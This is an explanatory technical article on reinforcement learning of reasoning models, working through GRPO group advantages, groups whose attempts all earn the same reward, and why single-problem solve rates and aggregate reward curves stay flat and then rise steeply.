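# Why reward curves jump in reinforcement learning of reasoning models: single-problem learning curves and groups that give no signal

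## What does a reward curve show, and how is it produced?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards further trains a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with integer answers or functions with unit tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 and say the method became central to the field through DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

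People who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning watch the reward curve, which plots average reward against training steps. On many runs the curve climbs from the start and then levels off. On others it stays almost flat for hundreds of steps and then rises steeply, even though the data and settings haven't changed. One explanation for the steep rise starts with what happens on a single problem. To judge that explanation, we need to know what the curve averages over.

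### One training step

At the start of each step, the trainer draws a batch of problems, and the current model writes several complete attempts at each one. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts on one problem form a group of size G. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in full, gives typical numbers. Its trainer draws 512 problems per step from a set of about 17,000, and G is 16. Sampling is random, so the rollouts in a group differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. A checker ignores the reasoning and compares only the final answer with the known one, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

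The trainer uses these rewards to update the model by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Suppose G is 8 and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.125, so the advantage is 0.875 for the correct rollout and −0.125 for each wrong one. The standard method also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.33, which gives roughly 2.65 for the correct rollout and −0.38 for each wrong one.

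The update then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct rollout more likely and every token in the wrong rollouts less likely, weighted by the advantages. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the update also makes a sensible opening in a wrong rollout less likely and a mistake in a correct one more likely.

If the one correct attempt had also failed, all eight rewards would equal their mean, so all eight advantages would be zero and the problem would add nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight attempts are correct. Either case is a zero-advantage group, while a group with both correct and incorrect attempts is a mixed group.

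After the update, the new model replaces the old one and the trainer draws the next batch. A "step" can mean either one round of sampling or one gradient update. DAPO splits the 8,192 rollouts from each round into sixteen portions and updates the model once on each, and the main plot in the DAPO report counts these updates as steps. A flat stretch of 1,600 steps on such a plot therefore covers only 100 rounds of sampling. From here on, a training step means one round of sampling and the updates that follow it.

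The procedure just described is, in outline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The DeepSeekMath project introduced it in 2024 as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect, and measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so removing it roughly halves the memory and computation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO "the workhorse of current verifiable reasoning training". But according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models and switched to PPO for GLM-5.2,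 because attempts at very long tasks had to be cut into pieces that the team couldn't easily average.

### Three curves that look alike

A reward curve is usually a plot of the mean reward on the training batch. Each step draws a new batch, so each point averages over different problems. It also includes any other terms in the reward. DAPO, for example, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, so that a mean of zero would correspond to half the answers being right, but it also subtracts a penalty from answers that run too long. Its reward can therefore rise a little because answers got shorter, even if accuracy did not improve. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, mentions a much worse case, in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

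Accuracy on a fixed test set is a different curve, measured on problems the model is never trained on. These sets are often small. DAPO tracks accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems across its two papers, and averages over 32 attempts at each problem. If the model goes from never solving one of those problems to always solving it, accuracy rises by 3.3 percentage points, so a few such changes in quick succession would look like a breakthrough.

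The explanation under test is about the solve rate of a single problem, which neither of these plots shows. The solve rate p is the probability that one rollout on the problem is correct under the current model, and p0 is its value before training. A problem curve plots one problem's solve rate against training steps, and an aggregate curve plots the mean over a batch or a test set.

We can only estimate p, a problem's true solve rate, by sampling. A group of eight rollouts gives an estimate in steps of one eighth, which is poor when p is low. A problem with a true solve rate of 5% produces eight wrong answers in about two groups out of three, so "unsolved" in a training log means only that no sampled rollout was correct. To get usable curves for individual problems, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained on the same 1,024 problems at ten consecutive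 steps, with eight rollouts per problem each time. They record the time to first positive, which is the first step at which an evaluation of the problem contains at least one correct rollout. This time depends on luck as well as on the model, and p may still be low when the first correct rollout appears.

Averaging also hides how much the model can learn from a batch. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.5, half the problems could have eight correct answers each and the other half eight wrong ones. Every advantage would then be zero, and the rewards would contribute nothing to the update. Alternatively, every group could have four correct and four wrong answers, and every problem would contribute. The reward curve would show 0.5 in both cases. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that loss and accuracy curves can look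 stable when the updates no longer have any effect. Some teams plot the missing quantity. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of this training at the scale of a trillion parameters, compares algorithms by how fast the share of all-failed groups falls, alongside the growth in reward.

### What counts as a jump

A rise in the reward curve counts as a sharp jump when it is short compared with the plateau, the nearly flat stretch before it. For example, a 50-step rise would be sharp after a 450-step plateau but not after a 30-step one.

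*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after a warm-up phase with partial credit, a model produced fully correct programs less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, and then its success rate climbed to nearly 100%. By contrast, the training run of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) has no initial plateau. Its training accuracy rose from 0.071 at the first step to 0.413 at step 50, and levelled off between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150 steps. The paper describes this as the usual pattern for a model that goes straight from pre-training into reinforcement learning.

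The way a reward curve is plotted can make learning look more abrupt than it was, for two reasons. If a team tests its model only every fifty steps, an improvement spread over forty steps can look like a single jump. And on an axis from 0 to 100%, a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks flat, even though it is a hundredfold improvement. So a plateau in the reward doesn't by itself show that nothing was changing.

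### How rarely one problem comes round

A trainer that works through 17,000 problems in passes, 512 per step, returns to each problem about every 33 steps. DAPO's interval is shorter because its trainer draws extra problems to replace the zero-advantage groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still uses the same 17,000 problems and batches of 512, but other runs differ a great deal. At one extreme, the standard run in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 6,400 grade-school problems, 32 at a time, for 200 steps, which is exactly one pass through the data.

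The last column of the table is simple division, the number of problems over the number per step.

| Run | Problems | Problems per step | Rollouts per visit | Steps between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, without the extra draws | 17,000 | 512 | 16 | about 33 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 17,000 | 128 | 8 | about 133 |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 6,400 | 32 | 8 | 200, the length of the run |
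| Sun and colleagues | 742 | 48 | 16 | about 15 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8 | 1 |

In the one-pass run, each training problem has only a single point, not a curve, so every change in training reward after the first step was measured on problems the model had not yet trained on. In the Qwen3-4B run with the smooth curve, the trainer had drawn 6,400 problems out of 17,000 by step 50. If it worked in passes, accuracy rose from 0.071 to 0.413 before any problem repeated. If it drew at random with replacement, only about one draw in six would have been a repeat. All or nearly all of this early gain is therefore transfer, which is a change in the solve rate of one problem caused by updates on other problems. Some of that transfer may be the model learning to present its answers in the form that the checker accepts.

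The intervals between visits also limit how fast the model can improve on a problem through that problem's groups alone. Suppose the model needs five mixed groups from a problem to go from mostly wrong to mostly right on it. At one visit every 33 steps, that takes about 165 steps. If the model improves that much within ten steps, most of the change must come from training on other problems.

### The explanation under test

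The account that starts from single problems consists of four claims, which use the term "flip" for a fast rise in one problem's solve rate from near 0 to near 1. The flip time is when the rate passes one half.

1. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward gives no gradient, so a problem that the model always fails or always solves contributes nothing for as long as that lasts.
2. Single problems therefore flip. Each stays unsolved for a while, is learned quickly once correct rollouts appear, and then stops contributing.
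3. The first correct rollout that the trainer happens to sample on a problem is what starts its flip.
4. The difficulty mixture, meaning the distribution of p0 over the problems of a dataset, sets the shape of the aggregate curve. Widely spread starting points give flips at many different times and a smooth average; problems bunched at the same low p0 flip close together, and the average jumps.

Zhu and colleagues start from roughly the first half of this: on hard problems, whole groups fail for many steps, the advantages vanish, and the problem later goes abruptly from unsolved to solved. These claims need separate support, however. That a group with identical rewards gives no gradient follows almost directly from the advantage formula, if we set aside any extra terms in the training objective. This explains why the curve stays flat but not why it then rises quickly, since a problem could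 just as well leave its plateau slowly.

The claim about the first success seems the most open to doubt of the four. If updates on other problems have been raising p all along, that improvement will eventually produce a correct rollout, and p would have kept rising even if the trainer had discarded that group. A success followed by a rise in the log fits this explanation as well as the claim that the first success caused the rise. To tell them apart, one would have to remove the update from the first success and see whether the flip still happens.

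A smooth reward curve is no evidence against abrupt flips on individual problems, because when problems vary in difficulty, their flip times are scattered and thousands of abrupt curves average out to a gentle slope. A jump in the average is only weak evidence for flips. Such a jump requires many problems to improve at about the same time, which could happen because they started at similar solve rates or because they all depended on one skill that the model had just acquired.

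## When does a group of attempts teach nothing?

Suppose that k of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation, σ, works out to √(k(G−k))/G. A correct rollout lies (G−k)/G above the mean and a wrong one lies k/G below it. Dividing both by σ gives the standard GRPO advantages:

- for a correct rollout, √((G−k)/k)
- for a wrong rollout, −√(k/(G−k))

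With one success in eight attempts, the advantages are √7 ≈ 2.65 for the success and −1/√7 ≈ −0.38 for each failure, as in the earlier example. When all attempts fail (k = 0) or all succeed (k = G), the division becomes 0/0, so trainers add a tiny constant to σ, which makes every advantage exactly zero.

Only the count k matters, and the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. For G = 8:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | σ |
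|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

### How hard a mixed group pushes

Computing an update from the advantages also requires each rollout's score vector, which is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. A small step in the direction of this vector makes the rollout more likely. The group's update is the average of its G score vectors, each multiplied by its rollout's advantage.

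In the group with one success, the correct rollout enters this average with weight 2.65/8, which is 0.33. Each wrong rollout enters with weight −0.38/8, and the seven of them together add up to −0.33. The two sides always balance like this, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. In general the k correct rollouts have a total weight of k/G times √((G−k)/k), which simplifies to √(k(G−k))/G. That is σ again. Bay and Yearick state the result as an identity:

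update = σ × (average score vector of the correct rollouts − average score vector of the wrong rollouts)

The standard deviation σ that GRPO divides by also ends up multiplying the whole update. It is zero when all rollouts agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split. It varies rather little among groups with mixed results. With eight rollouts, a single success already gives 0.33, so one lucky rollout can take a problem from contributing nothing to contributing at two thirds of the maximum weight. With 16 rollouts, a single success gives 0.24, about half the maximum. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by σ, multiplies the update by σ² instead. One success in eight then gives 0.11 out of a possible 0.25, so this variant puts relatively less weight on problems that the model rarely solves.

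Bay and Yearick call σ the length of the update, which seems too strong for a real network. σ equals that length only if the difference between the two average score vectors has length one, as it does in their simplified model with one parameter per problem. In a language model, that difference varies from group to group. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats σ and this difference as separate factors. It bounds the squared length of the update by σ², which equals k(G−k)/G², times the expected squared distance between the averages.

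The identity is also exact only for the first update after sampling. If a trainer spreads one round of rollouts over several updates, the model has already changed by the second one, so GRPO reweights and caps each token's contribution. These corrections all multiply the advantage, so a token with zero advantage still contributes zero.

### How often it happens

A group's rollouts are independent draws from the same model. All G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1−p)^G, so the probability of a zero-advantage group is

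p^G + (1−p)^G

| Solve rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a problem with p = 0.99 gives zero-advantage groups as often as one with p = 0.01. For small p, the chance of a mixed group is about Gp, so doubling the group size G roughly doubles that chance but also doubles the compute needed for sampling. At p = 0.001, a mixed group occurs about once in 125 visits to the problem with eight rollouts and once in 63 with sixteen.

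*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates the solve rate below which more than half of a problem's groups have zero advantage. This threshold is 0.083 for G = 8, 0.042 for G = 16 and 0.021 for G = 32, or roughly 0.69 divided by G.

These figures hold for a single problem. For a dataset, we have to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results. Putting the dataset's mean accuracy into the formula instead gives an answer that is too low. Plotted against p, the formula is a U-shaped curve that is high at both ends and low and almost flat in the middle. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that it is convex. Its second derivative, G(G−1)[p^(G−2) + (1−p)^(G−2)], is never negative for G of 2 or more, so the curve never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average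 of a convex function over many problems is at least as large as the function at the average problem.

Two datasets with the same mean accuracy can have very different shares of groups with zero advantage. If every problem has p = 0.5, 0.8% of groups of eight have zero advantage. If half the problems have p = 0.001 and the other half have p = 0.999, the mean accuracy is still 0.5, but 99.2% of groups have zero advantage.

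Aphale and Liu take the shortcut themselves, and their own results show how inaccurate it can be. A DeepSeek coding model with 6.7 billion parameters had a mean solve rate of 0.351 on their 40 test problems, from which they calculate that 3.2% of groups of eight would have zero advantage. They also report that the model's pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten rollouts on a problem is correct, was 0.838. So about 16% of sets of ten rollouts would contain no correct answer. Groups of eight must fail completely at least that often, so the true share of groups with zero advantage is at least five times the calculated share.

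### The shares in practice

Three of these papers report the share as logged during training, and the other two calculate it from solve rates. The problem sets in the table are MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenR1-Math and Big-Math (large mixed collections), and HumanEval+ (short programming tasks).

| Source | Model | Problems | G | Zero-advantage groups | Basis |
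|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | six Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 500 from MATH | 8 | 28% to 45% | logged |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 4 | 69% | logged, one run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40,000 from OpenR1-Math | 16 | 34%, all-wrong only | logged |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40,000 from OpenR1-Math | 16 | 24%, all-wrong only | logged |
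| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B | 215,608 in Big-Math | 8 | 44% | calculated from each problem's solve rate |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40 from HumanEval+ | 8 | 85% | calculated from the mean solve rate |

In the runs of He and colleagues, the smallest model had the highest share of groups with zero advantage and the largest model the lowest. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. They had picked 500 problems of medium difficulty, which the same model had solved between 30% and 50% of the time, but this did not ensure mixed groups. At those solve rates, only about 1% to 6% of groups of eight should have zero advantage, not 40%. The actual solve rates during training must have been spread far more widely than the selection suggests. Perhaps the original estimates were noisy, or perhaps training itself pushed problems towards the extremes.

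Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups twice as large, yet 33.6% of their groups were all wrong, compared with 24.8% of the smaller groups. Larger groups on the same problems would have lowered the share, so the difference must come from the problems or from other details of the set-up.

The 69% comes from 800 groups that Nie and colleagues logged over 200 steps, or only four groups per step. Every attempt was wrong in 55% of the groups and correct in 14.5%. If zero-advantage groups occurred independently, all four groups would have had zero advantage in nearly a quarter of the steps, and the rewards would have contributed nothing to those steps. Applying the formula to the model's starting accuracy of about 25% gives 32%, so this shortcut misses more than half of the zero-advantage groups here.

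That starting accuracy is oddly low, since He and colleagues list 66% on the same test for Qwen2.5-3B, an older model a third of the size. Many of the failures in this run were probably answers that the checker couldn't read or that were cut off at the length limit, rather than mistakes in arithmetic. The 69% was counted from this run, but it may not be typical of a nine-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems.

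Nie and colleagues also give a share of 90% for groups of two, which looks too high. Their figures match an estimate of each problem's solve rate from two rollouts: 57.5% of problems at 0, 22.5% at 1, and 20% at 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula counts half of the mixed pairs as if they had agreed. Counting the pairs directly would give 80%.

The 85% in the table needs the most care because it is calculated from test problems, not the problems the model trained on. Before the reinforcement learning began, Aphale and Liu had put their coding model through a long round of supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked solutions. By step 200 of the reinforcement learning, its mean solve rate on the 40 test problems had dropped to 0.020. At that rate, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.98 to the eighth power, or 85%. This calculation applies the mean rate to every problem,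 so the true share of all-failed groups on those 40 problems can only be higher. The training set consisted of 1,096 other problems, each of which an intermediate checkpoint had solved between 1 and 14 times out of 16, and nobody reports the share of all-failed groups for those.

Bay and Yearick calculated their 44% from published results with 64 attempts per problem, again not from a training run. They also drew groups of eight from those attempts and got 43%, so the formula works well when each problem has its own solve rate. The share of groups that give no signal falls slowly as groups grow, from 59% at G = 4 to 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because all 64 attempts had the same result. Some of these would surely give a mixed group eventually, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing it 64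 times in a row.

### What a high share means for performance

He et al. found that runs with more zero-advantage groups early in training tended to finish with lower accuracy. Across 245 runs, the average share of these groups over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on a MATH test set. The runs covered five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. Larger models tend to fail fewer problems at the start and also to reach higher final accuracy, so a strong negative correlation could appear even if zero-advantage groups did no harm.

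Zhang and colleagues report an even stronger correlation, −0.86, between the share of all-wrong problems and test performance. They compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and divided each variant's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint, so the better variant always gets a 1. All the points come from this one pair, so the correlation may mostly reflect that one variant was better throughout.

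Both results have a more basic problem. The share of all-wrong groups is also a measure of how good the model is, since a model that solves more problems leaves fewer groups without a success. Poor performance therefore produces all-wrong groups even if those groups have no effect on performance. Separating the two effects would require changing how many groups give a signal while keeping the model and the problems the same.

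The total share is even harder to interpret, because it also rises when training succeeds. In a simulation of 6,000 problems by Bay and Yearick, the share rose towards 100% as the model learned to solve its problems and its groups became all correct. Unless a log counts all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, its reader can't tell a stuck model from one that has nearly finished.

### When an all-wrong group still moves the model

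The leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. In an all-wrong group, every reward and every baseline is zero, so the group doesn't update the model. Bay and Yearick show that the leave-one-out advantage is always the mean-centred advantage multiplied by G/(G−1), where G is the group size, so the two methods give no signal on exactly the same groups. Aphale and Liu suggest that RLOO's baseline partly masks the problem, but this proportionality rules that out. Dr. GRPO also gives no signal on these groups.

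**Fixed and batch-wide baselines.** If the trainer subtracts a constant such as 0.5, or the mean reward of the whole batch, from each reward, every rollout in an all-wrong group gets the same negative advantage. The update makes those wrong answers less likely and shifts their probability to other answers. Nie et al. and He et al. both prove that, averaged over many such groups, this raises the solve rate.

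For hard problems this signal is faint, although Nie and colleagues describe it as full-strength. Their formula for the average update contains the gradient of p, which equals p times the average score vector of the correct rollouts. At p = 0.001, the gradient is about a thousandth the size of that vector. The update also lowers the probability of the particular wrong answers in the group, and it does so at full weight. Almost all of the change from any one group therefore shifts probability from those answers to whatever else the model was likely to write, which on a hard problem is usually another wrong answer.

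Without the division by σ, GRPO loses none of the average gradient by making no update on groups that are all right or all wrong. The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased, so its average over many draws is exactly the gradient of p, and the mixed groups alone supply all of it. A constant baseline has the same average, but every visit produces an update, which is mostly noise if p is small, whereas with a group baseline a hard problem produces no update on most visits and then a large one when an attempt succeeds. Standard GRPO, which divides by σ, makes updates on rarely solved problems larger still, by a factor that approaches √(G−1) as p goes to zero. A model can still learn over many visits from a problem with a nonzero solve rate, even though each all-wrong group teaches it nothing.

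If PPO's critic predicts a reward of 0.1 on a problem and all eight rollouts fail, each falls short by 0.1 and the update makes them less likely. PPO also estimates an advantage for each token, so if the critic's prediction rises halfway through a failed attempt and then drops, the tokens before the rise can get a positive advantage even though the final answer was wrong. An all-wrong group therefore generally changes the model, but whether the change is useful depends on how good the critic is. On a problem the model always fails, a well-trained critic will learn to predict zero throughout, and then PPO's advantages vanish too.

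Many training objectives contain terms that don't depend on the reward, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, and these can change the model even after a group in which every attempt is wrong. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues write out the gradient, and the KL term remains in it when all the advantages are zero. After an all-wrong group, the penalty therefore pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, except at the very start of training, when the two models are identical and the penalty has no effect. Aphale and Liu, in their main runs, and He and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so it can't have affected those results. An entropy bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible tokens. After an all-wrong group, it moves the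 model towards more varied attempts, whether or not they are correct.

**Format rewards and partial credit.** Wrong answers can get different rewards. Suppose a trainer gives 0.1 for putting the final answer in a box, and seven rollouts in an all-wrong group use the box while one doesn't. After division by σ, the seven each get an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. These are as large as the advantages in a group with seven correct answers, because dividing by σ cancels the size of the bonus. The group therefore updates the model at close to full weight, but only towards using the box. Aphale and Liu left format rewards out of their experiments to avoid hiding the signal from correctness.

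Partial credit for passing some of a program's tests, like the credit in Sun and colleagues' warm-up phase, also produces differences in reward among wrong attempts. The resulting update is more likely to help, since a program that passes more tests is often closer to a correct one. A penalty for long answers, like DAPO's, favours the shorter of the wrong attempts.

Finally, the model can change when a group's own gradient is exactly zero. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, usually carries over some momentum from earlier steps, and weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Aphale and Liu suspect that both further degraded their coding model once most of its groups gave no gradient, but they did not test this separately. Transfer from mixed groups elsewhere in the batch probably matters more.

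## Why would one problem stay unsolved and then be learned quickly?

The simplest model that produces a steep rise after a plateau has one problem and only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. A single adjustable number z sets the solve rate:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This z is the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at p = 0.5, −4.6 at p = 0.01 and −9.2 at p = 0.0001. Training changes p by moving z up or down.

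### Why the speed depends on the solve rate

A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much. The expected reward on this problem is p itself, so plain gradient ascent on the expected reward pushes z in proportion to that same slope:

dz/dt = c·p(1−p)

Here t is training time and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. To get the speed of p, we multiply by the slope a second time:

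dp/dt = c·[p(1−p)]²

The factor p(1−p) appears twice, for different reasons. When successes are rare, few rollouts contain anything to reinforce, so training changes z only slowly. When p is near zero, even a large change in z barely changes p. For example, raising z from −9.2 to −8.2 raises p only from 0.0001 to 0.00027.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is close to √(p(1−p)). The push on z is then c·√(p(1−p)), and the speed becomes

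dp/dt = c·[p(1−p)]^(3/2)

Rad, Filom and colleagues derive both laws from the same two-outcome model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). Their p is the probability of a wrong answer, so their equations have a minus sign in front.

Under either law, the solve rate p doesn't change at 0 or 1, and it changes fastest at 0.5. With c = 1, the top speed under GRPO is 0.125 per unit of time. The speed is about 127 times lower at p = 0.01 and about 125,000 times lower at p = 0.0001. Learning speeds up as p rises towards 0.5, so the curve bends upwards without any change in the data or settings.

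People often call such curves sigmoidal, which is accurate here only in the sense of S-shaped. The best-known S-shaped curve, the logistic, solves dp/dt = c·p(1−p), which requires the log-odds z to rise at a constant rate whatever the solve rate p. Under GRPO, z rises more slowly as p approaches 0 or 1, so the curve has much longer flat stretches than a logistic one.

### How long the climb takes

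The GRPO law has an exact solution. With c = 1, the time at which the solve rate reaches p is

t = 2(2p−1)/√(p(1−p)) + a constant

and the constant depends on the starting point. Rad and colleagues' closed-form solution is the same formula, solved for p.

Starting from p0 = 0.01, p takes 14.4 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 10.7 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Starting from p0 = 0.0001, it takes about 195 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 10.7. A harder problem has a longer plateau but then rises just as fast as an easier one. For small p0, the length of the plateau grows like 2/√p0, so a starting value a hundred times lower makes the plateau about ten times as long.

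The solution is symmetric, so the last part of the curve is as slow as the first. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 14.4 units. The error rate is still falling during this time, roughly as 4/t² in Rad and colleagues' analysis, but on a plot from 0 to 100% learning appears to have stopped. In this model, a problem never completely stops contributing, but it produces mixed groups less and less often.

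*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) is one of several papers that build on the fact that the signal from the raw reward, p(1−p), is strongest at p = 0.5. It argues that GRPO's division widens this best point to the whole range between 0 and 1. That seems overstated for hard problems. At p = 0.001, the factor that remains after the division, √(p(1−p)), is only 6% of its maximum, even with an unlimited number of rollouts.

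### Small groups make the plateau longer

With eight or sixteen rollouts, the push at low p is far weaker than √(p(1−p)), because most groups contain no success at all. Bay and Yearick give the exact average push for a group of size G. It is a sum over the possible numbers of correct rollouts k, each weighted by its probability:

average push = Σ P(k)·√(k(G−k))/G

When Gp is small, nearly all mixed groups have exactly one success. The k = 1 term has probability of about Gp and a push of √(G−1)/G, so the sum shrinks to roughly

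√(G−1)·p

The single-success approximation follows from Bay and Yearick's sum, though they mainly use a different approximation, designed for large groups. For G = 8 and p = 0.05, they report that the group achieves 0.54 of the large-group push. Adding up the terms gives 0.1175, and dividing that by √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218 reproduces their 0.54. The single-success approximation gives 0.132 instead of 0.1175, which is 13% too high because Gp is 0.4, which is not small. At p = 0.01 it is only about 2% too high. Their large-group approximation gives 0.67 instead of 0.54 at p = 0.05 and turns negative at p = 0.001, so it can't describe hard problems.

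Groups of two provide a second check. With two rollouts, the sum has only one term and equals p(1−p) exactly, so GRPO changes z just as the plain gradient does.

With the weaker push, p grows at a rate of √(G−1)·p² when it is low, so the time to leave the plateau is about 1/(√(G−1)·p0). This time scales as 1/p0, rather than 1/√p0 as in the large-group formula, so a starting p0 that is 100 times lower makes the plateau about 100 times as long instead of 10.

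The table compares the laws, all with c = 1. The entries for groups of eight come from integrating the exact sum numerically. Since c can differ between methods, the useful comparison is between the plateau time and the rise time within each row.

| Push on z | From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 0.001 to 0.1 | From 0.0001 to 0.1 | From 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (logistic curve) | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
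| GRPO, very large groups | 14.4 | 58 | 195 | 10.7 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 37 | 380 | 3,800 | 12.7 |
| Plain gradient | 95 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 26.6 |

Suppose that, with groups of eight attempts, a problem's success rate takes 50 visits to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Reaching 0.1 would then take about 150 visits if the rate started at 0.01, and about 1,500 if it started at 0.001.

On hard problems, dividing by the standard deviation speeds GRPO up by a constant factor but does not change how the plateau grows. With eight rollouts, GRPO's push is about three times that of Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own z and each used at every step. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the problems had a mean solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about language models, where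 problems share parameters.

Learning starts slowly because mixed groups are rare. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if we count only mixed groups, GRPO's expected update is the plain gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the solve rate. In the two-outcome model, a group with one success in eight moves z by 0.33 whether p is 0.01 or 0.00001, but such groups occur far less often at the lower p.

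### Waiting for the first success

An average push describes many problems at once, or one problem over many visits. It hides how long a single hard problem waits for its first push. If p doesn't change in the meantime, the expected number of visits up to the first mixed group is

1/(1 − (1−p)^G)

where the tiny chance of an all-correct group is left out. For p = 0.001 and G = 8, this gives the 125 visits mentioned earlier.

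If a problem comes up once every 33 steps, the interval estimated for DAPO, the expected wait is over 4,000 steps with eight rollouts and about 2,100 with DAPO's own group size of 16. Individual waits vary widely. With eight rollouts, about 9% of such problems would have a mixed group within the first 400 steps, while 37% would still have none after 125 visits.

So a problem's own samples will rarely be enough to make it solvable within a few hundred steps. If many problems with p0 near 0.001 do become solvable in that time, much of the improvement must have come from transfer. That transfer could come from other problems that are just as hard. If all of DAPO's 17,000 problems had p = 0.001, a batch of 512 groups of eight would still contain about four mixed groups, and 400 steps would produce about 1,600. The model would learn almost nothing from any single problem, but a skill that many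 of them share could be reinforced at every step.

This inference rests on assumed numbers, and it may not hold for two reasons. First, the true p0 may be higher than it looks. Even 64 failures in a row are compatible with p = 0.01, where the expected wait is only 13 visits, or about 430 steps. Second, some runs revisit their problems far more often. At Zhu and colleagues' rate of one visit per step, 125 visits take 125 steps.

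Whether the first success starts a flip depends on how far it moves z. If the step size is η, a group with one success in eight raises z by 0.33η. With η = 1, the first success raises p from 0.001 to 0.0014, and the expected wait for the next mixed group falls from 125 visits to 90. The problem is still on its plateau and needs many more successes to leave it. With η = 10, the same success raises p to 0.027. The next visit then has a 19% chance of giving a mixed group, so the rest of the climb can follow quickly.

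The kind of plateau depends on how much one success raises z. The changeover is at an increase of about 1, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. When the increase is much larger, the plateau is mostly a wait for the first success, and its length is largely luck. When it is much smaller, the plateau is a slow accumulation of many small gains, and the first success has no special role. The average length grows like 1/p0 in both cases, so we can't use this growth to tell them apart. We could use the spread of flip times among problems with the same p0, because pure waiting scatters them much more.

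A trainer can't simply raise η to make the first success count for more. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, approximate the gain in accuracy per rollout by

(η/N)·μp − (η/N)²·μn

where N is their number of rollouts per problem and the two μ terms don't depend on η or N. The second term comes to dominate when the learning rate is too high for the number of rollouts, and training then makes the language model worse. They add that a problem with 0.1% accuracy may need 10,000 rollouts for a stable gradient. They assert this figure without measuring it, but it has a plausible reading: 10,000 rollouts would contain about ten successes, enough to average out some of the accidents of any one of them.

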